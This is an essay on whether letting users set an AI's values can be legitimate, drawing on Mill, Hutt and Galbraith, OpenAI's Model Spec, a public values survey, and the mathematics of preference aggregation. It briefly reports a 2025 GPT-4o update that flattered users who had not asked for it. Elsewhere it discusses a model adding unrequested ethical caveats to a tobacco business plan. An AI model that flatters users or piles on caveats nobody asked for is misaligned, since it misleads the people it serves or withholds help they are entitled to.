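# User sovereignty and consumer choice as a basis for legitimate AI values

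## What it would mean for users to set an AI's values, and why that might be legitimate

User sovereignty is the view that the person an AI system serves should have the final say over that system's values. Others hold that the company behind the system should decide, or that the state should. Supporters of user sovereignty draw on two older traditions, the liberal case for leaving people alone in matters that concern only themselves and the economists' doctrine of consumer sovereignty. That doctrine holds that buyers' choices should direct production and that buyers are the best judges of their own welfare.

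Any response an AI gives to a request for advice favors some values over others, so someone has to decide which. Suppose two students each ask an assistant whether to take an accounting job in their home town or move away and try to make a living from music. One has parents who worked nights to pay for her degree, and she would think badly of advice that left them out. The other wants to hear about talent and regret, and would resent a lecture on duty. No reply suits both. A recommendation favors security or fulfillment, a list of pros and cons has to put something first, and declining to advise favors leaving people to work it out alone.

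### AI values and the parties who set them

An AI system's values, in this sense, are the priorities that show in what it refuses, recommends, emphasizes and trades off. This definition leaves open whether the system believes or wants anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used a similar definition in *Values in the Wild*. From 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude over eight days in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgment more than fact, and had Claude models label the values in each. They found 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" and "professionalism" each appeared in nearly a quarter of the conversations, while most of the others, such as "filial piety", were very rare.

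They also labeled how Claude responded to the values that users stated. It supported them, strongly or mildly, in 42.7% of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% (accepting the concern but suggesting another way to see it) and resisted them in 5.4%. In the rest, a little over a third, users stated no value. Among the conversations where users did state one, Claude supported it in about two out of three and resisted it in about one out of twelve. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users were trying to get harmful or explicit material.

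So users of Claude in early 2025 usually got an assistant that worked within their own values. That falls well short of sovereignty, because Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful and could have trained it otherwise. The figures also come from one company's older models, and models from the same family did the labeling, although human reviewers agreed with nearly all of the value labels they checked.

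Four parties can set an AI's values. The provider, which trains or runs the AI, has the most influence. Anthropic says it decides on a set of preferred behaviors and then trains Claude to produce them, and it publishes the values it hopes Claude will have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A business customer, such as a bank that builds a help desk on a provider's model, can add instructions. The user can customize the assistant through settings or standing instructions, or by choosing one model over another. The state can forbid or require certain behavior by law.

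AI systems have some values that nobody chose. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared 309,815 conversations across three Claude models and twenty languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, it found that Claude still leaned toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and toward rigor in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask about the same business plan could therefore come away with different levels of confidence in it. Anthropic does not know why the values vary and says it did not deliberately choose the variation. The differences between models, at least, were small compared with the variation between conversations. Still, such differences complicate the picture of a company imposing its philosophy on the public, because part of any assistant's default behavior, meaning what it does until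 someone changes it, is an accident of the training data.

Legitimacy is the right to decide a matter for others, which is different from deciding it well or having the power to decide it. A dietitian who lives next door may know what a family should eat and have a key to their house, but she has no right to restock their fridge. User sovereignty is a claim about who has the right to set an AI's values. A provider whose AI answered every career question wisely would still face the objection that it had no right to choose the AI's values for users.

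### Hutt's sovereign consumer

The economic half of the idea, consumer sovereignty, owes its name largely to the economist William Harold Hutt. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), Hutt called the consumer sovereign so long as he has not, as a citizen, handed over to political institutions "the power which he can exercise socially through his power to demand", or through refusing to demand. People can use their power over what society produces themselves, by buying or declining to buy, or they can give it to the state to use over everyone. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reprints a shorter version from the same book: "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys."

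Economists now use "consumer sovereignty" for two claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The first is that buyers' choices should direct what firms make, and the second is that buyers are the best judges of what is good for them. Hutt defended the first and put little weight on the second. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that he paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare and cared about who holds power in a free society. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, adds that Hutt never assumed that people always know what is best for them. He thought other people shaped most tastes, and he found the popular taste of the 1930s appalling, but he argued that a free society must tolerate it.

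The difference also applies to AI. Someone can believe that users' choices should determine what assistants companies build, and still doubt that users who prefer an assistant that never contradicts them are better off with one.

### Mill and neutrality between ways of life

Desmarais-Tremblay reads Hutt's phrase as a reworking of John Stuart Mill's idea that the individual is sovereign over himself. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for the harm principle, which holds that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against a person only to prevent harm to others. A person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", so others may try to persuade him for his own sake but may not compel him.

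In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives an example that applies fairly well to conversational AI. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. This exception matters for AI because a twelve-year-old can open it on a phone, and the argument here defends user sovereignty only for adults.

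Mill meant his principle to cover public opinion as well as law, and warned of "a social tyranny more formidable than many kinds of political oppression". So he would not have excused a powerful company simply because it is private. But his principle applies to compulsion, and an assistant that declines to write a speech leaves its user free to write it herself. Mill therefore gives advocates of user sovereignty a strong argument against a law that bars people from adjusting their own assistants, and a weaker one against a firm that does not offer the adjustment.

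Later liberals turned the same thought into a rule, known as liberal neutrality, about how governments should treat rival ideas of the good life. *Justice and human good* traces the reasoning. A legitimate state does not force people to live by principles they could reasonably reject, and people can reasonably reject any controversial view of how to live, so the state should be neutral between such views, as it should be between religions. Liberal neutrality has many critics, including communitarians, who think liberals overlook how far people's values come from their communities. Arneson (2003) offered an "autopsy" of the idea in *Liberal neutrality on the good*. In 2012 the political theorist Alan Patten wrote in *Liberal Neutrality* that its rejection was quickly becoming the consensus, even among liberals.

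Patten defends a milder form of neutrality. He argues that governments have a weighty reason to be neutral, but that other considerations can outweigh it, and that governments owe no neutrality to ways of life that deny other people the chance to direct their own. He also judges neutrality by whether a policy accommodates rival ways of life equally, rather than by the intentions behind it. For example, a state might give the majority's religion official standing because it expects citizens to obey more readily, without taking any view on whether that religion is true. This policy would fail Patten's test even though the state's intentions are neutral between faiths.

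Patten's test is useful for AI. A provider may make its assistant cautious to avoid scandals, with no opinion on whether caution is part of a good life. People who like frank talk about drugs, sex or risk still get a worse product than people who do not. By Patten's test, the provider is not being neutral, though it may not owe anyone neutrality. Patten argues only about governments, and notes that their reason to be neutral does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company that serves a vast public is not clearly comparable to either.

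### The argument in four premises

The case for user sovereignty puts these materials together.

1. Disagreement: people reasonably disagree about values.
2. No imposition: neither a firm nor a state may settle that disagreement for them without their authority.
3. Own affair: what a person's assistant does mainly concerns that person.
4. Own judge: an adult's choices are the best guide to that adult's values and good.

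If the two students' question had one plainly right answer, a provider could train it in and neither student would have a reasonable complaint. Disagreement rules this out, so somebody's contestable values have to govern the reply. By No imposition, those values can't come from the provider or the legislature unless the students have authorized them. That still leaves room for a vote among all users, or a rule that each student's church decides. Own affair excludes these options too, because if the reply mainly concerns the student who asked, hers is the only authority needed. By Own judge, her choices show what she values, so an assistant that follows them carries her values and not somebody else's theory of them. Her choice should therefore set the assistant's values, and those values are legitimate because she chose them.

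The steps are consistent, but the argument depends heavily on the word "mainly". When the assistant drafts a letter to the student's landlord, its work also affects the landlord. The student's authority does not cover that effect, because she cannot consent on the landlord's behalf. This limit follows from the argument's own logic.

A provider might also reply that users authorized it when they signed up. That reply is somewhat persuasive if users knew which values they were accepting and could have chosen another provider, but much less so if they just clicked through a page of terms.

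The argument can still hold without premise 4, since Mill and Hutt both defended people's right to choose badly. But we could no longer be sure that people's choices reveal what they value. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train an AI on users' choices, because the AI would then learn something other than their values.

### Three versions, and a dilemma

People who say that users should decide can mean different things. Unlimited choice lets users change anything, including an assistant's refusal to help hurt someone. People who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, already come close to this. Choice within bounds lets users decide within limits that no user may change, and OpenAI promised something like this in 2023. With choice among rival products, each firm sets the values of its assistant and users pick a firm, much as readers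 pick a newspaper.

The argument for user choice does not justify letting users set an AI's values without limits. It would do so only if an assistant's conduct concerned no one but its user, and a letter that an assistant writes to a user's landlord also concerns the landlord. The argument better supports choice within limits that exclude other people's affairs, but someone has to set those limits, and their authority to do so would also need to be justified.

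Choice among rival products is the closest to Hutt's idea of consumer sovereignty and requires the least of companies. Its weakness is that a product's values come bundled with its other features. Anthropic's comparison found that its Sonnet 4.6 model leaned toward warmth and deference to the user, while Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth. A person who picks one of them for its price or its skill at programming also gets its temperament, probably without having thought about it, so it is hard to see how that choice authorizes the temperament.

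The same dilemma underlies every version. Values set by firms lack authority, but values set by users may license harm to people who had no say. Some writers would deny the claim about firms, because a company owns its product and may design it as it likes, just as a publisher may turn down a manuscript. This argument is persuasive where there are many publishers, but less so where a handful of AI systems provide a large share of a society's advice. Others would deny that users' freedom adds any new danger, since the law already punishes fraud and libel whether or not the culprit used an AI. But legislators wrote most of that law for people acting at human speed, and much harm, such as bullying or flooding a review site with invented complaints, is either legal or too easy to commit and too widespread to prosecute.

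Under Mill's harm principle, the state seems to have the best claim to set the bounds on users' choices, because preventing harm to others is the only purpose for which Mill allowed it to use force. However, people reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The dilemma supports letting users choose within bounds, but it doesn't settle who should set them.

### Purchases as votes

Supporters of the market answer the question of authority by saying that buyers have already voted. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that "the market is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote", and Ludwig von Mises and Lionel Robbins took up the comparison. It is attractive because a minority in a market can get what it wants without persuading anybody, whereas the losing side in an election gets the winner's policy. For example, people who want a brusque assistant could get one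 even if most users want a kind one. In a 1932 letter to Robbins, Hutt counted this representation of minority demands among the merits of competition.

The oldest objection is that some people have more money to spend. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, point out that democracy gives each person one vote while the market gives the richest people millions. Hutt knew this, and in the same letter he set "the complication of unequal distribution of wealth" aside. He gives two replies in his book. The first is that goods for the poor often get cheaper to make as more people buy them, so the number of poor buyers can lead producers to serve their tastes. The second is that where this is not enough, the state should equalize opportunity through public education, progressive income tax and heavy taxes on inheritance.

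The reply about costs works for software, where serving one more user costs little compared with building the system. It helps less where a few large customers provide most of the revenue. A corporation that buys assistants for a hundred thousand employees will have more influence on how the assistants behave than a schoolteacher on a free plan, and the employees will have to accept the result. By proposing taxes, Hutt in effect admits that purchases confer authority only under fair background conditions, which a provider cannot create by itself.

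John Kenneth Galbraith made a deeper objection in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), arguing that sellers use advertising and salesmanship to create many of the wants they then satisfy. He objected to the origin of these wants, not to their being frivolous or even immoral: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." In his analogy, if demons woke a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts, it would make sense to find him shirts, but if he had bred the demons himself, he might do better to have fewer of them.

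Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He argued that people learn almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want Jane Austen's novels if nobody had written novels, yet no one concludes from this that literature is worthless. Sellers influence tastes, but each competes with all the others and with everything else in a person's surroundings, so no single seller determines what anyone wants. Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He added that even if a consumer heard from only one producer, other people's example would soon have a stronger influence.

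Hayek was right about literature, but his confidence about the rest depends on how goods were sold in 1961, and a personal assistant changes some of those conditions. It talks with one person, perhaps daily, in private, and its provider can adjust how it talks. The conversation includes neither rival sellers nor the neighbors whose example Hayek relied on. None of this proves that assistants shape their users' values to any great degree. Huang and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user stated a value, Claude expressed the same value, but their method could not tell who had voiced it first, and Galbraith's question depends on that order.

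The objection from merit goods is that users may choose values for an AI that leave them worse off. A merit good is something, such as schooling, vaccines or museums, that a government provides or subsidizes because it thinks people will buy too little of it for their own good. Candor may be a merit good in an assistant, because people who would gain from hearing that their business plan is weak might switch the criticism off if they could.

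Defenders of consumer sovereignty reply that officials are usually worse judges than buyers, and they have some evidence. The economist Jesse Cunha (2014) compared food aid with cash aid for poor villagers in Mexico and found no sign that food served them better or that they spent the cash on unhealthy things. This supports letting people choose their own groceries, but it is weak evidence about flattery, which works by making people feel well served. Mill's example of the bridge suggests a better answer. A provider that makes candor the default but lets adults turn it off is like someone who warns a person that a bridge is unsafe and then lets them cross. The provider compels nobody, though it still decides the content of the warning.

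### Where the cases press on the premises

Each of the ten cases that follow bears mainly on one premise. Four concern the premise that the choice is the user's own affair: drivers who choose how a self-driving car treats other road users, an image tool that harmed people who never chose it, personal agents that bargain with one another, and an audit of ChatGPT during the 2026 American midterm elections, which raises a worry about facts the whole public needs to share.

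The argument that people are the judges of their own values is harder to defend in three cases: the attempt to train models on one person's values, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in which what users approved of differed from what they valued, and religious assistants, whose users may not regard their values as theirs to choose. With uncensored models, which seldom refuse anything, the question is how much of the demand reflects reasonable disagreement about values and how much reflects a wish to do harm. The remaining argument is that letting users set an AI's values avoids imposing other people's values on them. Its most sympathetic case is that of dissidents who run models on their own machines. OpenAI's policy since 2023 shows what happened when a provider accepted this argument in principle but kept setting the limits itself.

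## OpenAI's promise of user-defined values within bounds, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI accepted much of the argument for user sovereignty. Users had been sharing replies they considered politically biased or offensive, and the company thought many of the complaints were valid. Its response, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), described AI as a tool for individuals that should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society".

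OpenAI planned to improve ChatGPT's default behavior so that most people would feel it respected their values before they had adjusted anything. It also planned to let users define their AI's values within broad bounds, even if the AI then said things that OpenAI strongly disagreed with, and to give the public a say in both the defaults and the bounds. OpenAI wrote that trying to settle all of this alone would mean failing its charter's commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power".

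The company also saw two dangers in unlimited customization. One was malicious use, which harms third parties and so falls outside a user's authority anyway. The other was "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". This second worry sits less easily with user choice, because some people would choose exactly such an AI. OpenAI was keeping open the possibility of overruling users for their own good. (In 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people who had not asked for flattery.)

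### The order of authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI worked out the details in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, first released in May 2024. The edition it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) put more weight on customization and on "intellectual freedom", meaning that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model does not cause significant harm.

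OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October edition, ranks instructions by their source into five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. In the Spec, "developers" are mostly businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec | No help with biological weapons |
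| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | A business customer | OpenAI | A bank's help desk discusses only banking |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | Developers; users too, if it is a default | Be objective |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Developers and users, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

The top two levels of the Spec contain hard rules, or bounds. Most of the rest consists of defaults that users can change. Users can change guidelines implicitly. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear without being told to. Defaults at the user level, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that these should not "quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit request keeps the change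 visible.

This distinction is good for user sovereignty. The model may infer from a user's history how to apply a guideline, but a woman whose past conversations suggest that she is a conservative should not start getting a conservative's version of the facts unless she asks for it. OpenAI adds that in ChatGPT, customization and personalization should never override anything above the guideline level. It isn't obvious how this fits with letting users set objectivity aside. It probably means that a personality setting or a remembered fact can change the model's tone, while changing its objectivity takes a direct request.

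Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a speech against her town's plan to close the library, and tells it to leave out the council's side. No root rule forbids this. She is an adult, so the rules for minors do not apply, and she is using ChatGPT directly, so no outside business has added instructions. The model is objective by default, which would favor mentioning the council's reasons, but her explicit request overrides that default. Her message is also angry and full of slang, so the model may drop its usual polite tone without being told to.

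If she makes the same request in a civics app whose owner has told the model to always present both sides, the owner's instruction outranks hers, and she does not get her speech. If she returns to ChatGPT and asks for a letter that plays on a recently widowed neighbor's loneliness to win his support, the model should refuse whatever she or a developer writes, because OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted manipulation. This last limit is easy to reconcile with user sovereignty, since her authority over her assistant does not give her authority over her neighbor.

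### What users can change, and what they leave alone

ChatGPT's settings give users some of what OpenAI promised. By January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users could choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. They can also write standing instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a slider, added for paying users in August 2026, that sets how much effort the model puts into a reply. These settings mostly affect the manner of replies, so someone who wants career advice that puts family duty above self-fulfillment has to say so in her own words.

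OpenAI has added bounds for users under 18. In December 2025 it wrote principles for them into the Spec, and its update of August 18, 2026 clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began that month to move every user it could identify as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT, with no romantic language and no suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. These limits are consistent with the argument for user sovereignty, which covers only adults. But OpenAI has to estimate users' ages, and an adult it mistook for a teenager would lose choices she should have under that argument.

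"Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, is harder to reconcile with the promise because it applies to adults and is a root-level rule. OpenAI says the rule is meant to keep the model from drawing people away from others or making them emotionally dependent on it, even if they think of it as a companion. OpenAI describes root rules as mostly preventing catastrophes, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to subvert the order of authority. Letting a lonely man have a chatbot that encourages him to depend on it would not obviously cause any of these.

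The rule may well be wise, because dependence could weaken the judgment that makes his choices worth respecting, and his family may suffer if he withdraws from them. But the rule rests largely on OpenAI's view of what is good for him, and he cannot switch it off.

Most of an assistant's values come from defaults, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "the defaults of a model are powerful". Many more workers join a company pension when their employer enrolls them automatically than when they have to sign up, although they are free to choose either way. An AI's defaults are harder to notice than a pension deduction. A user can see that ChatGPT is chatty, but she may never find out that it usually gives one consideration more weight than another, and so never think to change it.

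How far user choice can justify an assistant's values therefore depends on how many people exercise that choice. If only one user in twenty ever changed a default, OpenAI would in effect be setting the values for the other nineteen. Some default is unavoidable, and those users may be content with it, but that doesn't mean they authorized it, since users who don't know they can change a default haven't decided to keep it.

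OpenAI can also change a default for everyone at once. In January 2026 it made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. The same month it shortened the standard thinking time of a related model because it had observed that people preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting, which users had to select deliberately, and did not fix this until February 4. OpenAI can remove a model that users have chosen, as it did that February when it retired GPT-4o and several others from ChatGPT. Every choice within ChatGPT lasts only as long as OpenAI offers it, which is one reason some people run their own models.

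### OpenAI's refusal to judge morality

In March 2026 OpenAI defended its approach on philosophical grounds. It said that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow the order of authority, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI argued that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

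One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan. If it opens with ethical questions that the user must address first, OpenAI counts that as a violation.

Here OpenAI applies the No imposition premise to itself, and the approach has some merit. A model that weighed every request against the social good would bring its maker's opinions into millions of private decisions. A short list of prohibitions, which anyone can read in advance, interferes with far fewer decisions and gives critics specific rules to object to.

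But OpenAI makes moral judgments when it writes the list. It has decided that a model should help a user write a business plan for selling tobacco, without comment, although tobacco kills a great many people, most of whom have no part in the plan. It has also decided that a model should not help a campaigner tailor a message to exploit one voter's weaknesses. Both decisions are defensible, but they are not neutral. OpenAI more or less grants this in the same document, where it says that deciding what "helpful and safe" means takes "inherently value-laden decision-making".

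OpenAI also sets the bounds. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that some rules had previously stood outside the order of authority, but the February 2025 edition put all of them inside it, so OpenAI, which occupies the top level, can change the rest. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders can send comments.

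One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A company is entitled to protect its reputation, but a limit that exists for that purpose is hard to describe as one "defined by society", because it responds to the people likely to complain, who may not represent society as a whole.

Anthropic uses a similar ranking in *Claude's Constitution*, with itself first, then business customers, then users. Users may adjust some defaults, for example by asking Claude for crude language or harsh feedback, or by telling it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal troubles, if nothing indicates that they are at risk. Businesses can widen or narrow what users may change, but they may not turn Claude against users' basic interests, and Claude should always tell people what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. The larger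 difference is that Anthropic relies less on rules and more on training Claude to have good values and judgment. This brings Anthropic closer to judging morality for the public by OpenAI's reasoning, though arguably both companies do so and Anthropic leaves more of the judging to the model.

### Why businesses outrank users

In the civics app, the owner's instruction overrode the user's. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects any who restrict their users too tightly to be "less competitive in an open market". This is consumer sovereignty almost as William Harold Hutt described it, because the owner knows that users who cannot command the app can still leave it.

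The reasoning works for a civics app, which people can delete in a few seconds, but less well where the user is not the buyer. A man disputing a charge with his bank has to use the assistant the bank chose, and he is unlikely to change banks over the way it talks. Few users will leave over a restriction they cannot see, and OpenAI itself notes that users may not know what a developer has told the model and may have different goals from the developer.

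OpenAI answers that users can always get what it calls a transparent experience in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It promises never to use hidden instructions there to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, and says it means to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue. A bank customer who wants a charge refunded can therefore use ChatGPT to understand his rights or draft a complaint, but this doesn't help him with the bank's own assistant, which may be the only one that can issue the refund.

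There is still a good reason to let businesses set some rules. A pharmacy is responsible for what its assistant tells people about drugs, and could hardly offer one if any customer could change the rules on dosage. This justifies a business's control over its own service, but does not show that users would have agreed to the rules. The more essential the service, the weaker a user's continued use is as evidence that she agrees.

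### The survey of a thousand people

OpenAI's most serious attempt to let society define the limits was a survey published in August 2025. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different replies, and explained each ranking.

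OpenAI then gave its GPT-5 Thinking model the Spec and had it rank the same replies accordingly. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

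OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would close the gaps. A researcher read the responses and proposed new wording. Separately, a model proposed wording and tested whether it raised agreement with the participants. Staff then accepted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, gives the text of one accepted change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content. It now allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. It still bans exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group.

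OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to produce more tailored political content. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI declined because of the risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work first.

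The refusal on political content is easy to defend. Participants judged single replies without considering what would happen if every campaign had such a tool, and the people receiving this content would be third parties. But if these reasons make the limit legitimate, its authority comes from the harm it prevents, and the survey adds little.

A consultation transfers authority only if the people consulted can bind the company, and OpenAI's participants could not. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions, and it never showed participants the final proposals. It also said it would be less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of authority. So the public had the least influence over the hard bounds, which no user can alter and for which the 2023 promise most needed society's consent. OpenAI listed legitimacy among the study's limitations, but its main concern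 was how much of the process it had automated.

The survey produced good evidence that people disagree. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote and rated for 986 prompts. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some participants wanted arguments on both sides, while one criterion called for a clear, one-sided stance. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another asked for the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, but warned that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

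A vote on questions like these would needlessly produce losers, because each user can have the kind of answer she prefers. OpenAI has said that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values, which would suit such cases better than one improved average.

Participants were less permissive when a request affected somebody else. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants gave a negative rating to the idea that the model should comply as long as its advice was legal. The sample was small and the manager was fictional, but the result suggests that ordinary users believe users' authority has stricter limits than the law sets.

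### The adult mode that did not arrive

Erotica is a simpler test of the promise, because a story that an adult reads alone concerns other people much less than a hiring decision does. In October 2025, within two months of publishing the survey, OpenAI seemed ready to act on it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer more to users who had proved their age, including "erotica for verified adults", under a principle of treating adults like adults. When people criticized the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

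Altman had promised the feature for December. That month an OpenAI executive moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March the company postponed it again without setting a new date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. A spokesperson said OpenAI still wanted to release it but was prioritizing other work, including better personalization. Reports later in March said the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) mentions scrutiny from staff and investors, and says OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had confirmed the hold and said it was shifting its focus to other products.

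By September 2026, the adult content option still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted.

Some of these reasons are better than others. If OpenAI cannot reliably tell adults from children, the feature affects people who have no authority to choose it, and waiting is reasonable. The worry about emotional attachment concerns adults' own good. Mill's remedy for that kind of risk was a warning, but a warning is not much use until the risk is known, so the research could be worth waiting for. Investors' discomfort and competing priorities are ordinary reasons for a company not to build something, but they have nothing to do with limits set by society, since bookshops in many countries can legally sell adults the kind of story that ChatGPT will not write.

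OpenAI does not compel anyone by leaving the feature out. People who want it can use a competitor such as Grok, which is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions, though they would also have to accept Grok's other values.

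## Training models to fit one person's values

A person who leaves ChatGPT for Grok swaps one company's set of values for another's. If developers could train a model on each user's judgments, nobody would have to choose between companies' values. The student whose parents worked nights would get an adviser that took the parents into account without being told to. Whether user sovereignty is technically possible depends on how well such training works and for which users.

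### How many people's ratings become one score

Developers give a chatbot many of its values through preference training. They show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply. Then they adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce replies that score well.

Most reward models use an equation called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

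P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices. The equation has no term for the rater, so if two people reliably disagree, the model treats their disagreement as inconsistency in one person's choices.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the student's question about whether to accept an accounting job near home or leave to make music. One reply puts fulfillment first and the other puts family first. Eighty people favor fulfillment and twenty favor family. People are a little inconsistent, so each picks the reply she favors nine times out of ten. Fulfillment then wins 74% of all the comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the equation gives it a lead of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points. A chatbot trained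 to maximize this score will put fulfillment first for everybody, including the twenty people who favor family.

If the reward model also takes the user as an input, it can score replies for a particular person and so fit the two groups separately. Fulfillment then scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20 points, higher for the eighty and lower by the same amount for the twenty.

| Users | Lead for fulfillment, pooled score | Choices predicted correctly | Lead for fulfillment, user as input | Choices predicted correctly |
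|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 who favor fulfillment | 1.05 | 90% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 20 who favor family | 1.05 | 10% | −2.20 | 90% |
| All 100 | 1.05 | 74% | Depends on the user | 90% |

A developer who looked only at the overall figure of 74% would miss the problem. The second score helps the minority without hurting the majority. This is Gârbacea's (2026) main argument for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. But the example assumes that the reward model has seen plenty of choices from every user. Real users rate few replies, so the model has to rely on data from people who seem similar, and someone with unusual values has fewer such people.

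Pooling also loses information about how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If leaving the grant out makes the answer one point better for 80% of students and ten points worse for the other 20%, the average student loses 1.2 points, but the answer without the grant still wins 80% of the comparisons.

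Pooled scores can also go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled score ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. Suppose the student's question now has a third possible reply, a neutral list of pros and cons. This time, 60 of 100 raters rank family first, the list second and music last, while 40 rank the list first, music second and family last. The list wins 140 comparisons (40 against family and 100 against music), family wins 120 and music wins 40. The chatbot learns to give the list, although 60 raters preferred the family reply. Gârbacea calls this kind of result "preference mediocrity".

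Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters under such a rule have a reason to misstate their preferences. Someone who wants family to win could rank the list last, even though she prefers it to music. Scoring replies for each user separately would mostly remove that incentive, since each user would be voting only on her own assistant. This advantage of user sovereignty over a public vote on AI values doesn't depend on users being wise.

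### The 2024 definition and its bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, named personalized alignment and gave an early account of it. They define it as "the conditional adaptation of an LLM's outputs to an individual user". An ordinary language model predicts each next word from the words before it, while a personalized one also uses information about who is asking. They compare the ordinary model to an off-the-rack suit, which fits people of average build fairly well, and the personalized one to a tailored suit.

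The definition leaves out people who shop around for a model that already suits them. It also falls short of what user sovereignty requires. Kirk and colleagues say they do not assume a personalized model will do what its user would endorse on reflection, particularly if it learns from her behavior rather than from what she tells it.

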